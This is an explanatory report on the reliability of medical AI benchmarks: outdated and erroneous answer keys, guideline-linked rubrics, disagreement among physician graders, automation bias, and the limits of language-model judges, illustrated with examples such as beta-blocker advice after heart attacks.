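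A document's date may differ from the date of its advice. In England, the PDF of NICE's *Acute coronary syndromes* has a 2024 copyright line, but NICE published the guideline in November 2020. According to the update log (NICE, 2020), the December 2024 changes only added links to other guidance. Some recommendations are marked "[2007, amended 2020]" because NICE changed their wording without reviewing the evidence. The log lists a 2020 review of how long to continue beta-blockers, but only for people with a reduced ejection fraction. To find out when NICE last reviewed its advice for a patient with an ejection fraction of 60%, a grader would have to check the date beside that recommendation.

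Amendments are easy to miss because journals publish them separately. Rao, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2025) corrected the American guideline nine months after it came out. Duke University's catalogue entry gives the correction's date and page number but not its content, so a grader has to open the correction to learn whether it affects beta-blockers. Where a paywall blocks the full text of a guideline, the abstract may not help, as with the 2025 American guideline, whose abstract does not mention beta-blockers.

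The claim about starting the drug would also be wrong in some other countries. Primary Care Notebook's *NICE guidance* reports that English doctors should offer a beta-blocker once the patient is stable and, if the ejection fraction is not reduced, consider continuing it for 12 months. *Conflicting data support selective approach to beta-blocker use post-MI* (Chapman, 2025) reports that the 2025 Australian guideline advises doctors to consider withholding the drug if pumping function is preserved and they have reopened the blocked arteries. The sentence in the conditional answer could therefore be right for a patient in Boston but wrong for one in Sydney if it left out the word "American".

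Recording the date and exact wording matters most for web pages, because some websites change their text without notice and others show no date. Two graders who check such a page a month apart can reach opposite verdicts even if both read it correctly.

The conditional answer contains at least eight claims that a grader could check, which would take more than an hour at ten minutes each. Test designers usually check the claims once and store the results in an answer key, which gradually goes out of date as the sources change.

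### How an old key can reverse a ranking

Suppose guidelines have changed on 60 of a test's 1,000 questions since it was written, but nobody has updated the answer key. A current model gives the new answer to all 60 and is right on 900 of the other 940. An outdated model gives the old answer to all 60 and is right on 880 of the others.

| Answers marked right | Current model | Outdated model |
|---|---|---|
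| The 940 questions with sound keys | 900 | 880 |
| All 1,000 questions, old key | 900 | 940 |
| All 1,000 questions, corrected key | 960 | 880 |

The old answer key puts the outdated model 40 questions ahead of the current model, when it should be 80 behind. Each superseded answer shifts the gap by two questions, because the current model loses a mark and the outdated model gains one. The current model leads by only 20 on the questions whose answers are still correct, so 21 superseded answers could be enough to reverse the ranking.

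Real models are less consistent. Suppose instead that the current model gives the new answer to 42 of the 60 questions, the old answer to 9 and some other answer to the rest, while the outdated model gives the old answer to 42, the new answer to 9 and some other answer to the rest. The outdated model would still score higher on the old key, by 922 to 909. Correcting the key would put the current model ahead, by 942 to 889. Dropping the 60 questions would also rank the models correctly, but it would remove the questions that test whether a model is current.

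Huang and colleagues found a similar effect with their older lung cancer questions, more than half of which no longer match the latest guideline. When they trained the small model Qwen3-4B on current cancer guidance, its score on those questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2%. All eight methods they tried for giving the model current knowledge lowered this score. After the training, the model's accuracy on newer lung cancer staging cases rose from 44.8% to 58.4%. Its score on the older liver cancer questions, most of which were still valid, also rose, from 63.1% to 82.1%.

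But the outdated key may not explain the whole drop. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on the same lung questions, so it must have given the key's answer on many questions where that answer no longer fits the guideline. Either Gemini was relying on older guidance, or the old answer was often still the best option offered.

Epstein (2026) took unusual care to keep the answer key current in *AusClinBench*, a test of 142 questions on Australian clinical rules. For each question, Epstein stored a link to the source, the date of access, the exact sentence supporting the answer and the date the rule took effect. A program later reopened each page to confirm that the sentence was still there.

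One answer key was out of date despite the program's check. The question asks how long an Aboriginal teenager needs preventive treatment after one episode of acute rheumatic fever, an illness that can damage the heart, when no heart disease followed. The key, taken from a 2017 review article, was ten years or until age 21. The Australian guideline changed this in 2020 to at least five years or until age 21, whichever is longer. Of 28 models, 19 gave the current rule and were marked wrong, while 8 gave the 2017 rule and were marked right. The program probably missed the error because the 2017 article still contains the same sentence, and this kind of check can detect a changed page but not a new document published elsewhere.

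Correcting that key moved each model's score by only 0.7 percentage points, but small errors matter when a test has a pass mark. Epstein wanted to know whether the leading model was clearly above or below 95%. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 92.7%, with a confidence interval of 87.1 to 96.0%, so the result was inconclusive. If two of the keys it had matched turned out to be wrong, the whole interval would fall below 95% and the model would fail. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote all the keys himself, and nobody had independently reviewed them.

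Agreement among models cannot replace this review. Most models were right on the rheumatic fever question, and the answer key was wrong. But on a question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation, all 28 models were wrong, and 25 of them gave the earlier recommendation. Correcting the keys by majority vote would have fixed the first key but replaced the correct answer in the second with an outdated one.

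### Keys that were wrong from the start

Many errors in answer keys have causes other than age. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, rechecked MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test in which models calculate medical scores from patient notes. Its developers had used GPT-4 to extract the facts from each note and computer scripts to calculate the reference answer.

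The recheck had three phases:

1. Five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, audited each of the 1,047 test answers. At least four of the five runs found a clinically significant error in 279 answers (26.6%).
2. Five new runs recalculated each score without seeing the original answer, and could reply that the score was impossible to calculate. They reached a firm result on 887 questions. It differed from the original by more than 5% on 220, and on another 66 the notes did not allow a calculation. Together these make up 27.3% of the test.
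3. Physicians recalculated 50 of the scores on which the old and new answers differed most, usually without seeing either. They agreed with the new answer on 37 and with the original on 10.

Ye and colleagues describe the 27% as a minimum because they left out the 160 questions on which the runs gave conflicting results. The estimate still comes largely from one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both the audit and the recalculation used it, so their similar totals could partly reflect shared mistakes. The physicians' results are stronger evidence, but they cover only the most disputed questions, with one physician for each. They do not mean that 80% of the original answers were wrong.

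The errors were often obvious. In one case, GPT-4 appears to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, a different blood protein. In another, a script counted part of a coma score twice. A third question asked for a correction that applies to patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. The right response is to abstain, which would have been marked wrong under the original answer key.

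These errors made good models look worse. Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected ones. The errors can also affect training, because developers reuse test answers to reward models. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on the original answers and another on the recalculated ones. On the 50 questions that physicians had checked, the first copy scored 38.4% and the second scored 51.9%.

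Some medical calculations also change over time. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), an audit of all 55 calculators in the test, points out that models must recall the right version of a formula. For example, a standard equation for kidney function has a 2009 and a 2021 version, so a question that doesn't specify one can have two defensible answers.

Researchers had found faults in medical exam keys before this. Google's *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) described how clinicians rechecked MedQA, the licensing exam set, for missing information, wrong answers and ambiguity. The clinicians judged whether information was missing before they saw the key, so that it would not bias them. Their agreement on whether a key was wrong was about 90% overall but 81% on the questions that Google's model had answered incorrectly, where a faulty key was most likely to have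 lowered its score.

Even careful reviewers cannot always tell whether an answer key is wrong. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), clinicians assessed a model's answers to 319 difficult MedQA questions without seeing the key. When the clinicians disagreed with the key, the researchers could not tell whether the clinicians were mistaken, the key was wrong, or British and American practice differed. Other faults are obvious from reading the question. *Medmarks* (2026) found a MedQA question that depends on a missing heart tracing, and a MedMCQA question whose four options are just the letters A, B, C and D.

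Reference labels for free-text answers can be incomplete too. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) re-examined MedExpert, a set of chatbot answers on maternal health and young adults' mental health in which annotators had marked factual errors. An automated judge flagged some passages that the annotators had passed, and medical experts who reviewed these passages found errors in 78% of them. Training or testing a model on the original labels would have meant treating those passages as correct.

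### Linking rubrics to versions of guidelines

Rubrics go out of date just as answer keys do, and a criterion's source can be harder to trace. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, criticise HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, because physicians wrote its rubrics from expert opinion. They argue that this can build one region's or one doctor's habits into the scoring. *GAPS* (2025) similarly objects that HealthBench has "no formal link" between its rubrics and the strength of medical evidence.

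Mutisya and colleagues propose tying the scoring to version-controlled guidelines, which have a dated record of every change. Each criterion would link to a guideline, criteria with better evidence would count for more, and an override would allow for circumstances that the guideline does not fit. For instance, a criterion about starting a beta-blocker could link to the relevant sentence of the 2025 American guideline but not apply to a patient with severe asthma. If the societies revised that sentence, software could find every criterion that depends on it.

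Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built much of this in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. Their test has 1,536 questions and 6,411 criteria, and every criterion containing a medical claim links to a passage in a specific version of a source. During construction, a program marked each criterion as verified, lacking evidence or unsuited to the patient, and physicians reviewed its findings.

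These links make a criterion easy to audit, but graders can still disagree about how it applies. Three physicians graded one model's answers to 159 cases built from real laboratory reports. Each physician's agreement with the others (kappa) was 0.64 to 0.81 on whether the answer had identified the right evidence, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on whether it had applied the evidence correctly to the patient. Linked criteria can also reward citing sources more than giving good advice. An answer earned credit for identifying evidence only if it stated the rule and named a source, so a model could give the patient sound advice and still lose those marks. The ten models averaged just 0.165 out of 1 for identifying evidence.

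One objection to the proposal is that guidelines lag behind the evidence, and version control would record that lag but not shorten it. The literature search for the 2025 American guideline ended in April 2024, ten months before publication. A rubric that followed the guideline in December 2026 would leave out more than two and a half years of research, including the REBOOT and BETAMI-DANBLOCK trials.

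Guidelines also conflict between countries, so a rubric based on American guidelines could penalise a correct answer for an Australian patient. Linking each criterion to a country as well as a guideline version would solve this when the question names the country. Otherwise, the rubric would have to accept several answers or reward the model for asking which country the patient is in.

Guidelines also have gaps, but these may be smaller than critics expect, at least in the questions test designers choose. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared clinical guidelines with the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a related test based on clinicians' conversations with chatbots.

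| Result of the comparison | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A passage in the guideline supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline does not cover it | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 |
| The guideline states that evidence or consensus is lacking | 9 |
| The criterion is not clinical, for example about formatting | 150 |

Guidelines supported 89% of the 985 clinical criteria, which weakens the view that physician-written rubrics are mainly opinion. But a language model did most of the matching, and the researchers lowered their claim to 86% to allow for errors. A criterion can also have guideline support and still not suit the patient. The 28 criteria that contradicted guidelines deserve a physician's attention most, because a rubric generated automatically from guidelines would reverse them, even where the physician who wrote them knew of newer evidence.

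### Snapshots, expiry dates and living guidelines

One way to keep an answer key from becoming outdated is to tie it to a date. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering Strategies in Microsatellite Instability Cancers* lists the exact version of each guideline behind its questions, such as version 3.2025 of the US colon cancer guideline, dated 24 April 2025. Guan and colleagues went further and named the year in each question. However, a high score on such a test shows only that the model's answers match that year's advice. The prompt also has to state the date. Epstein's prompt named Australia but gave no date, so if someone reused the test with the same key, a model that answered with a later rule could lose marks.

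Test designers could also give each question an expiry date, after which it would not count until someone had rechecked it. The interval should depend on the topic. The lung cancer guideline that Huang and colleagues studied changes so often that its questions would need checking every two or three months, whereas the liver cancer questions could wait longer. A guideline might still change the day after a check, so where a body publishes numbered versions, it would be safer to review the questions whenever a new version appears. Neither method would have caught the rheumatic fever answer key, which was already out of date when Epstein wrote it.

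At ten minutes per question, rechecking a test of 1,000 questions would take about 167 hours each time. Ye and colleagues reduce the work by having models search for likely errors and sending physicians only the largest disagreements. They argue that developers should maintain medical tests as "living documents". Bergamaschi and colleagues avoid much of the rewriting by generating new cases from each edition of a reference work that BMJ's editors maintain.

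Living guidelines reduce the lag through frequent revision, but they make answer keys go out of date sooner. *SentryLine* (2026) includes a test based on the American Society of Clinical Oncology's living guidelines for breast and prostate cancer. Two clinicians checked the reference answers for 105 conversations against the guidelines and accepted, revised or rewrote each answer. But the researchers indexed the guidelines only once, so the test reflects a single version of documents that continue to change. The clinicians would have to repeat at least part of their work after every relevant revision.

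Whichever method a test uses, its developers should keep the models' original answers. When Epstein corrected the answer key for the rheumatic fever question, he could rescore the stored answers without rerunning any model. He couldn't do this for the version of the question that supplied the rule, because its prompt had contained the outdated text.

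## Physicians as graders

Almost every test described so far relies on physicians to write a rubric, check an answer key or confirm an automated judge's scores. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, provides a large public record of how physicians do this work.

According to *Medmarks*, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote HealthBench's rubrics, with separate criteria for each conversation. A language model generated most of the conversations from situations the physicians had listed. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *ClinConsensus* that there are 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so an answer can lose marks for a harmful statement. GPT-4.1 decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

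To test whether GPT-4.1 grades as physicians would, OpenAI had physicians mark a large sample of answers against 34 general criteria. The criteria cover behaviour such as hedging, asking for missing context and referring emergencies. Because two or more physicians marked the same answers, their marks are also useful apart from the comparison with GPT-4.1.

### Where physicians disagree

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks from 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer.

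Much of the agreement on the other 77.5% of cases could be due to chance. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and two people who marked at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is therefore only about 0.37.

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the marks by source. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4%, which means few graders were consistently much stricter or more lenient than the rest. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% came from everything else, including how good the particular answer was, how a physician judged it against the criterion, and chance.

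Borgohain and Mariathas treat this remainder as inconsistency among physicians, but some of it arises because some answers are better than others. When two graders give yes-or-no marks, the variance due to disagreement is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11. This is roughly 60% of the total variance of 0.18. A little over 20% of the total comes from differences between answers that the physicians agreed about.

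The causes of the disagreement are mostly unknown. Features such as answer length and criterion wording predicted it only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.58), so a test designer could not use them to send the contentious cases to extra graders. The clearest pattern concerns uncertainty. Physicians had separately classified 711 of the conversations as containing reducible uncertainty, only irreducible uncertainty, or neither.

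| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only a question that medicine has not settled | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |

The physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion and did not have to settle the medical question, which may explain why unsettled medical questions caused no extra disagreement. Two cardiologists who disagree about beta-blockers at an ejection fraction of 60% can still agree that a chatbot's answer described the evidence as divided. They have more room to disagree if the patient has not given her ejection fraction, because one may insist that the chatbot should have asked for it while the other is satisfied with an answer that covers both possibilities.

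Disagreement followed a similar pattern across types of criteria. Physicians disagreed least about hedging (19.2%) and most about seeking context (30.0%), with emergency referrals at 25.8%. Graders can see a hedge in the answer, but they have to imagine a question the chatbot failed to ask. They can also agree more easily that an answer contains a hedge than that the hedge is warranted.

These two findings may overlap. The comparison by type of uncertainty does not appear to adjust for the criterion, and criteria about seeking context presumably apply mostly to conversations with missing information. Some of the 28.0% may therefore be due to the criteria. The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying every missing fact would leave most of the disagreement.

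Another limit of the data is that 94.1% of cases had only two graders, so when they disagreed, nobody can tell which physician was the exception. No physician marked the same case twice, so it is impossible to separate lasting differences of opinion from momentary ones. The momentary ones could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

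### When graders share an old rule

Even if the physicians rarely disagreed, they could still be wrong. Suppose two physicians mark 100 answers about beta-blockers after a heart attack against the criterion "The advice is current". Half of the answers recommend lifelong treatment for everyone, and half give the conditional advice. The table compares three invented pairs of graders.

| Pair of physicians | Agreement | Kappa | Marks that are right |
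|---|---|---|---|
| Both apply the superseded rule | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| One applies the superseded rule, the other the current one | 0% | −1 | 50% |
| Both apply the current rule, but each makes random slips on 10% of answers | 82% | 0.64 | 90% |

A test designer who chose graders for their agreement would keep the first pair, who are wrong every time.

Neither kappa nor any other agreement statistic can reveal errors that the graders share, because these statistics are calculated from the graders' marks alone. If a medical society reversed its guideline, every right mark could become wrong, but kappa would stay the same. To detect the errors, someone has to compare the marks with an outside source, such as the guideline itself.

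When two physicians give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. A disagreement rate of 22.5% therefore means that the physicians' average accuracy is at most about 89%. Their accuracy could be much lower, because both could be wrong in any number of the cases where they agree.

In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid make a similar argument using 5,105 HealthBench cases about whether an answer was factually correct. GPT-4.1 and two clinicians marked each case, and all three agreed on 66% of them. If GPT-4.1 was wrong in all the other cases, it was 66% accurate and the clinicians about 88%. If GPT-4.1 was always right, the clinicians were 78.5% accurate. The marks fit both possibilities, so they cannot show whether the model or the clinicians grade better. Both calculations assume that a unanimous mark is right, which would be false wherever all three had learned the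 same outdated rule.

### How current physicians' knowledge is

How often this happens depends on how many physicians still apply old rules. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 62 evaluations of how physicians' knowledge or quality of care relates to their age or years in practice. Performance fell with experience on every outcome in 32 of them (52%) and on some outcomes in another 13. Thirteen found no relationship, and only two found that performance rose with experience on some or all outcomes. The review covers research published up to June 2004, before doctors carried reference works on their phones, so the decline may be smaller now. Still, it gives no reason to assume that a senior physician's knowledge is more current than a junior grader's.

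Newer surveys ask physicians about particular guidelines. *Perception Regarding the NICE Guideline on Antibiotic Prophylaxis against Infective Endocarditis* surveyed specialists about NICE's 2008 change to its advice on giving antibiotics before dental procedures to prevent a heart infection. Only 48.7% said they had known of the guideline when it came out. Years in practice made no significant difference.

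Clinicians who know about a change in guidance may still not accept it. Oral and facial surgeons were the most aware of NICE's new advice, at 78.2%, but 54.5% of them disagreed with it. As graders, those who disagreed might mark an answer down for following the new advice. A test of whether answers are current would then measure the graders' medical opinions instead.

In other surveys, 40% of general practitioners were unfamiliar with Europe's 2019 cholesterol guideline (*Addressing current challenges in optimization of lipid management following an ACS event*), and 50.7% of 144 doctors in Sudan did not know of new recommendations on blood thinners (*Barriers Interfere With Wide Usage of NOAC for Prevention of Thromboembolic Events*). In interviews for *User perceptions of surgical antimicrobial prophylaxis guidelines in orthopaedic surgery*, some staff at an Australian hospital did not know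 that one dose of antibiotics was now enough for certain fracture operations. One anaesthetist explained that they did not read the hospital's guideline system in their spare time.

Physicians who have heard of a guideline may not remember what it recommends. *Healthcare providers’ awareness and knowledge of recommendations on cardiovascular risk management* reports on 226 health professionals. About two thirds of them knew of both the older and the newer European recommendations on heart risk in people with rheumatic diseases. Those who knew of both averaged 6.2 out of 15 on questions about the content, compared with 5.2 for those who knew of neither. Asking graders whether they are familiar with a guideline is therefore a poor way to select them.

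These surveys do not give a general rate of outdated knowledge, because many physicians ignore surveys and researchers tend to study guidelines that they suspect doctors have missed. On beta-blockers, general practitioners seem to have moved away from the old rule fairly early. *Long-term beta blocker prescribing after myocardial infarction in European primary care (PRACTITIONER)* presented 604 general practitioners from 20 countries with invented patients who had preserved pumping function after a heart attack. Between July 2023 and October 2024, before the REBOOT and BETAMI-DANBLOCK results were published, 89.2% chose to stop the drug for at least one patient. Most of these doctors would probably question the words "for life", but they might be less likely to notice that the overclaiming answer goes too far in the other direction.

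Judging whether a conclusion is too strong is a separate skill. In *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, older physicians were worse at recognising overstated conclusions. Physicians who had led research were better at this but also tended to be too critical of abstracts with appropriate conclusions. If the same holds for chatbot answers, a panel of physicians who have led research would catch more overclaims but also penalise more answers whose confidence the evidence supports.

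Physicians may also grade by a different standard from the one they practise. Kaul and Khurshid cite large studies in which only about 55 to 60% of care followed guidelines, whereas guidelines supported at least 86% of the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional. The contrast is stronger in Zheng and colleagues' Chinese benchmark. Physicians from leading hospitals answered 285 of its cases in writing, and other physicians scored each answer against a rubric of 30 criteria. The answers met 10 criteria on average. The physicians may have written short answers, but a rubric this long covers much more than a doctor would normally write.

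Kaul and Khurshid suspect that physicians who have to grade in the abstract defer to official documents instead of using their experience. If so, a grader's marks could depend heavily on which edition of a guideline they remember.

### Errors in fluent answers

A physician with current knowledge can still accept a wrong answer from a machine. Qazi and colleagues tested for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, in a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

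Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% in the group with unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group with errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so if performance on the others was unaffected, the average loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

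The trial is strong evidence that fluent errors mislead doctors, but its participants were making diagnoses under time pressure. Graders have the answer in front of them and know their job is to find faults, which should make them more alert. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave physicians a task closer to grading. They built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 dermatology physicians first answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then read CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

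CORA helped the physicians overall, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. CORA posed a risk in the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and CORA was wrong.

| Physician's view of CORA's sources | Decisions | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source supports the wrong answer | 25 | 23 (92%) |
| At least one source supports it | 23 | 8 (35%) |

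The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random. The physicians may have found support mainly where the wrong answer was most plausible, and they might have given up some of those right answers even if they had found no source.

Even so, the result is worrying for tests of whether answers are current, because an outdated answer can cite a real source that fully supports it. The answer about lifelong beta-blockers could quote an old guideline word for word. A grader who checked only that the source was real and said what the chatbot claimed would pass the answer.

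The rate of such errors also depends on how researchers count them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI advice, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. That 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it isn't directly comparable with the dermatology result, in which physicians gave up 17 of 48 right answers when CORA was wrong. As a share of all assessments, the dermatology figure would be only about 2%. A test designer needs the rate among the AI's wrong answers to know how many errors a physician would let through.

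Asking the model to explain itself may not help. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, even when visual explanations were added.

### References, panels and specialists

Graders can look up the guidance, discuss an answer with colleagues and keep to their own specialty. These precautions are sensible, but most of the evidence that they help is indirect.

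Looking things up works best when someone has already found the right document. Zeng and colleagues did this for the two surgeons who checked 300 answers in ChronoEvo. The answers covered 183 guideline revisions, far more than two surgeons could be expected to know. However, no surgeons graded the same answers without the documents, so the study does not show how many errors the documents prevented.

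It is harder for physicians to find the document themselves. In the Gemini study, primary care physicians who had their usual reference works wrote plans that followed BMJ's guidance only 50.5% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 outscored physicians on HealthBench Professional even when the physicians had unlimited time and internet access. Both comparisons measure how well physicians write answers, and checking one claim may be easier than writing a complete plan. Still, they suggest that a doctor with a search engine will not necessarily find and apply everything relevant.

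Panels reduce random errors, because one physician's mistake is unlikely to be another's. They are less reliable when many physicians still apply the same outdated rule. If 20% of physicians apply it, they will form the majority in about 10% of randomly chosen panels of three. That figure rises to 35% if 40% apply the rule and to 65% if 60% do. In the 60% case, a panel is more likely to be wrong than a single physician.

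The dermatology study shows that a panel can be informative and still miss many errors. Three physicians judged CORA's sources on each of 192 questions. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a majority found at least one source that supported the answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But these percentages imply that CORA gave 24 wrong answers and that the panels found support for 11 of them. The physicians judged the sources and not the answers, so this does not measure how well they would grade, though it does show that three people can read the same misleading source the same way.

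Discussion could work better than a vote, because one physician who knows that a guideline has changed can show the others the new version. *HealthBench Professional* (OpenMFM, 2026) uses a more thorough process than a vote, with at least three physicians reviewing each example over three phases. A record of the panel's reasons for the 28 criteria that contradict guidelines would let later graders tell deliberate departures from mistakes.

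Graders probably know current advice better when the questions are in their own specialty. Oral surgeons and cardiologists, who treat the patients concerned, were much more aware than the average respondent of the change in NICE's advice on antibiotics. But a specialty is a large field, and specialists can miss advice within it. *Barriers and facilitators for the uptake of the national INOCA recommendation* surveyed 134 Dutch cardiologists about national advice on patients whose hearts get too little blood although their main arteries are not blocked. At least 54 of them (40%) did not know of the advice or had not read it, even though most of that group were treating such patients. Only about 12% of the cardiologists approached replied, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject than the rest.

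In the HealthBench data, physicians who graded within their specialty agreed with each other no more often than those who graded outside it. This is weak evidence against matching physicians to cases by specialty, because the dataset does not include physicians' specialties. Borgohain and Mariathas had a language model assign a specialty to each conversation, then assumed that each physician's specialty was the one they had graded most often. On average, that specialty covered only 42% of a physician's cases. Agreement is also the wrong measure of whether matching works. Two cardiologists might disagree more than two general practitioners because only one of the cardiologists had read the latest trial.

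## Language models as graders

Few test designers can afford to have physicians read every answer, so many use an automated judge, as OpenAI does for HealthBench. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 medical studies that used one, including 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

An automated judge writes a verdict, sometimes after reasoning, and a program extracts the score. Researchers may run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. When the judge chooses between two answers, researchers may also swap their order, because some judges favour whichever comes first.

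With a good reference, the judge mainly has to compare two texts. Without one, it has to rely on what it learned in training. Suppose Llama 3.1 grades the conditional answer about beta-blockers without a reference. The answer cites guidelines and trials that came out after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. Chatbots sometimes invent studies, so Llama 3.1 could easily mark the trials as fabricated. It might also pass the lifelong answer.

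In Epstein's Australian test, 25 of 28 models gave the earlier recommendation on the vaccine question. If those 25 had graded other models' answers without an answer key, they would probably have marked the current recommendation wrong.

### Judges that cannot answer the question

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how a language model's own knowledge affects its grading. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 on maths and reasoning. Experts marked 1,200 answers from six models, and five of those models graded the same answers. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement (kappa) with the experts when it marked single answers as correct or incorrect.

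| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| An expert's answer | 0.59 | 0.81 |

When GPT-4o did not know the answer to a question, its unaided grades were little better than chance. Giving it an expert's reference answer largely solved the problem, and doing the same for the other four judges helped them too. With a reference answer, the small model Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the experts more closely (0.54 and 0.56) than GPT-4o did without one.

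A faulty reference can be worse than none. The researchers edited some expert references so that they looked the same but reached a wrong conclusion. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' overall kappa was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with a faulty one, largely because they rejected correct answers that differed from the reference. An outdated answer key can have the same fault, being well written but wrong in one decisive detail. Judges occasionally overruled a faulty reference and graded correctly, but too rarely for test designers to rely on it.

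Experts do not have to write every reference themselves. GPT-4o's references, once verified by experts, worked nearly as well as the experts' own (0.61 versus 0.69). The checking is essential, though, because 15 of the 40 maths and reasoning references that GPT-4 wrote for an earlier test were wrong or inconsistent.

These questions were not medical and the judges are older models, so the exact figures may not apply to current medical judges. Newer models can answer more questions unaided, but no judge can have learned of a guideline published after its training. Retrieval could supply the guideline, but only 6 of the 134 studies reviewed by Li and colleagues gave the judge retrieved documents.

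### Shared blind spots

A judge may also miss a model's error because it has learned the same one. Li and colleagues warn that this is a particular risk when the judge and the model come from the same family, because they have similar training data and gaps in knowledge. They base this warning on earlier research and did not measure the effect. Such pairings must be common, since 90 of the 134 studies used a judge from OpenAI, whose models are also among the most tested.

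Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, language model judges approved incorrect answers more often when they had written the answers themselves. The gap was especially large when the judge had no reference answer or used its own, and smaller when it had one from an expert. This could be because the judge is missing the same knowledge when it grades as when it answers, or because it favors a familiar style.

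Using a judge model from another company helps only if that model has not learned the same outdated advice. Companies train their models on much of the same medical literature, and an old rule about beta-blockers appears throughout it.

Panels of judges, like panels of physicians, cannot correct an error that all their members share. Li and colleagues report that panels had some of the highest agreement with experts, including 90% for a panel of three models on lung cancer care. But *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) compared three judges with one human annotator on 200 free-text answers about medical images and could not show that their majority vote was an improvement. The judges erred in different directions, which is when a vote should help most.

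### Finding what an answer leaves out

A judge needs medical knowledge most when it has to notice what is missing from an answer. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenBioLLM-70B as judges on this task. It used 540 answers from MedExpert, which covers maternal health and young adults' mental health, and 1,281 from HealthBench. The scoring instructions ranged from a simple three-point scale to a checklist for each question.

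The judges could barely tell complete answers from incomplete ones, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.66. Even with the judges' help, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to find 90% of the incomplete ones. Adding worked examples to the prompt made the judges flag many more answers, including more of the complete ones.

Even when the judge and the clinician both marked an answer incomplete, their explanations often differed. The judge's explanation included the clinician's main concern in only 24.6% of these cases. The concerns partly overlapped in 45.2% and were different in 30.2%. For example, the clinician marked an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy incomplete because it didn't warn about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's explanation cited the lack of a list of warning signs and of conditions that make exercise unsafe. A developer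 who revised the answer using only the judge's feedback would have left the clinician's concern unaddressed.

A test of whether answers are up to date could go wrong in the same way. A judge might fail the lifelong answer because it doesn't list side effects. The verdict would be right, but it wouldn't be evidence that the judge can recognise outdated advice.

When the judge failed an answer that the clinician had accepted, it was usually because of a gap the clinician considered inessential. The judge's assessment most often made no mention of the clinician's concern when it passed an answer the clinician had failed.

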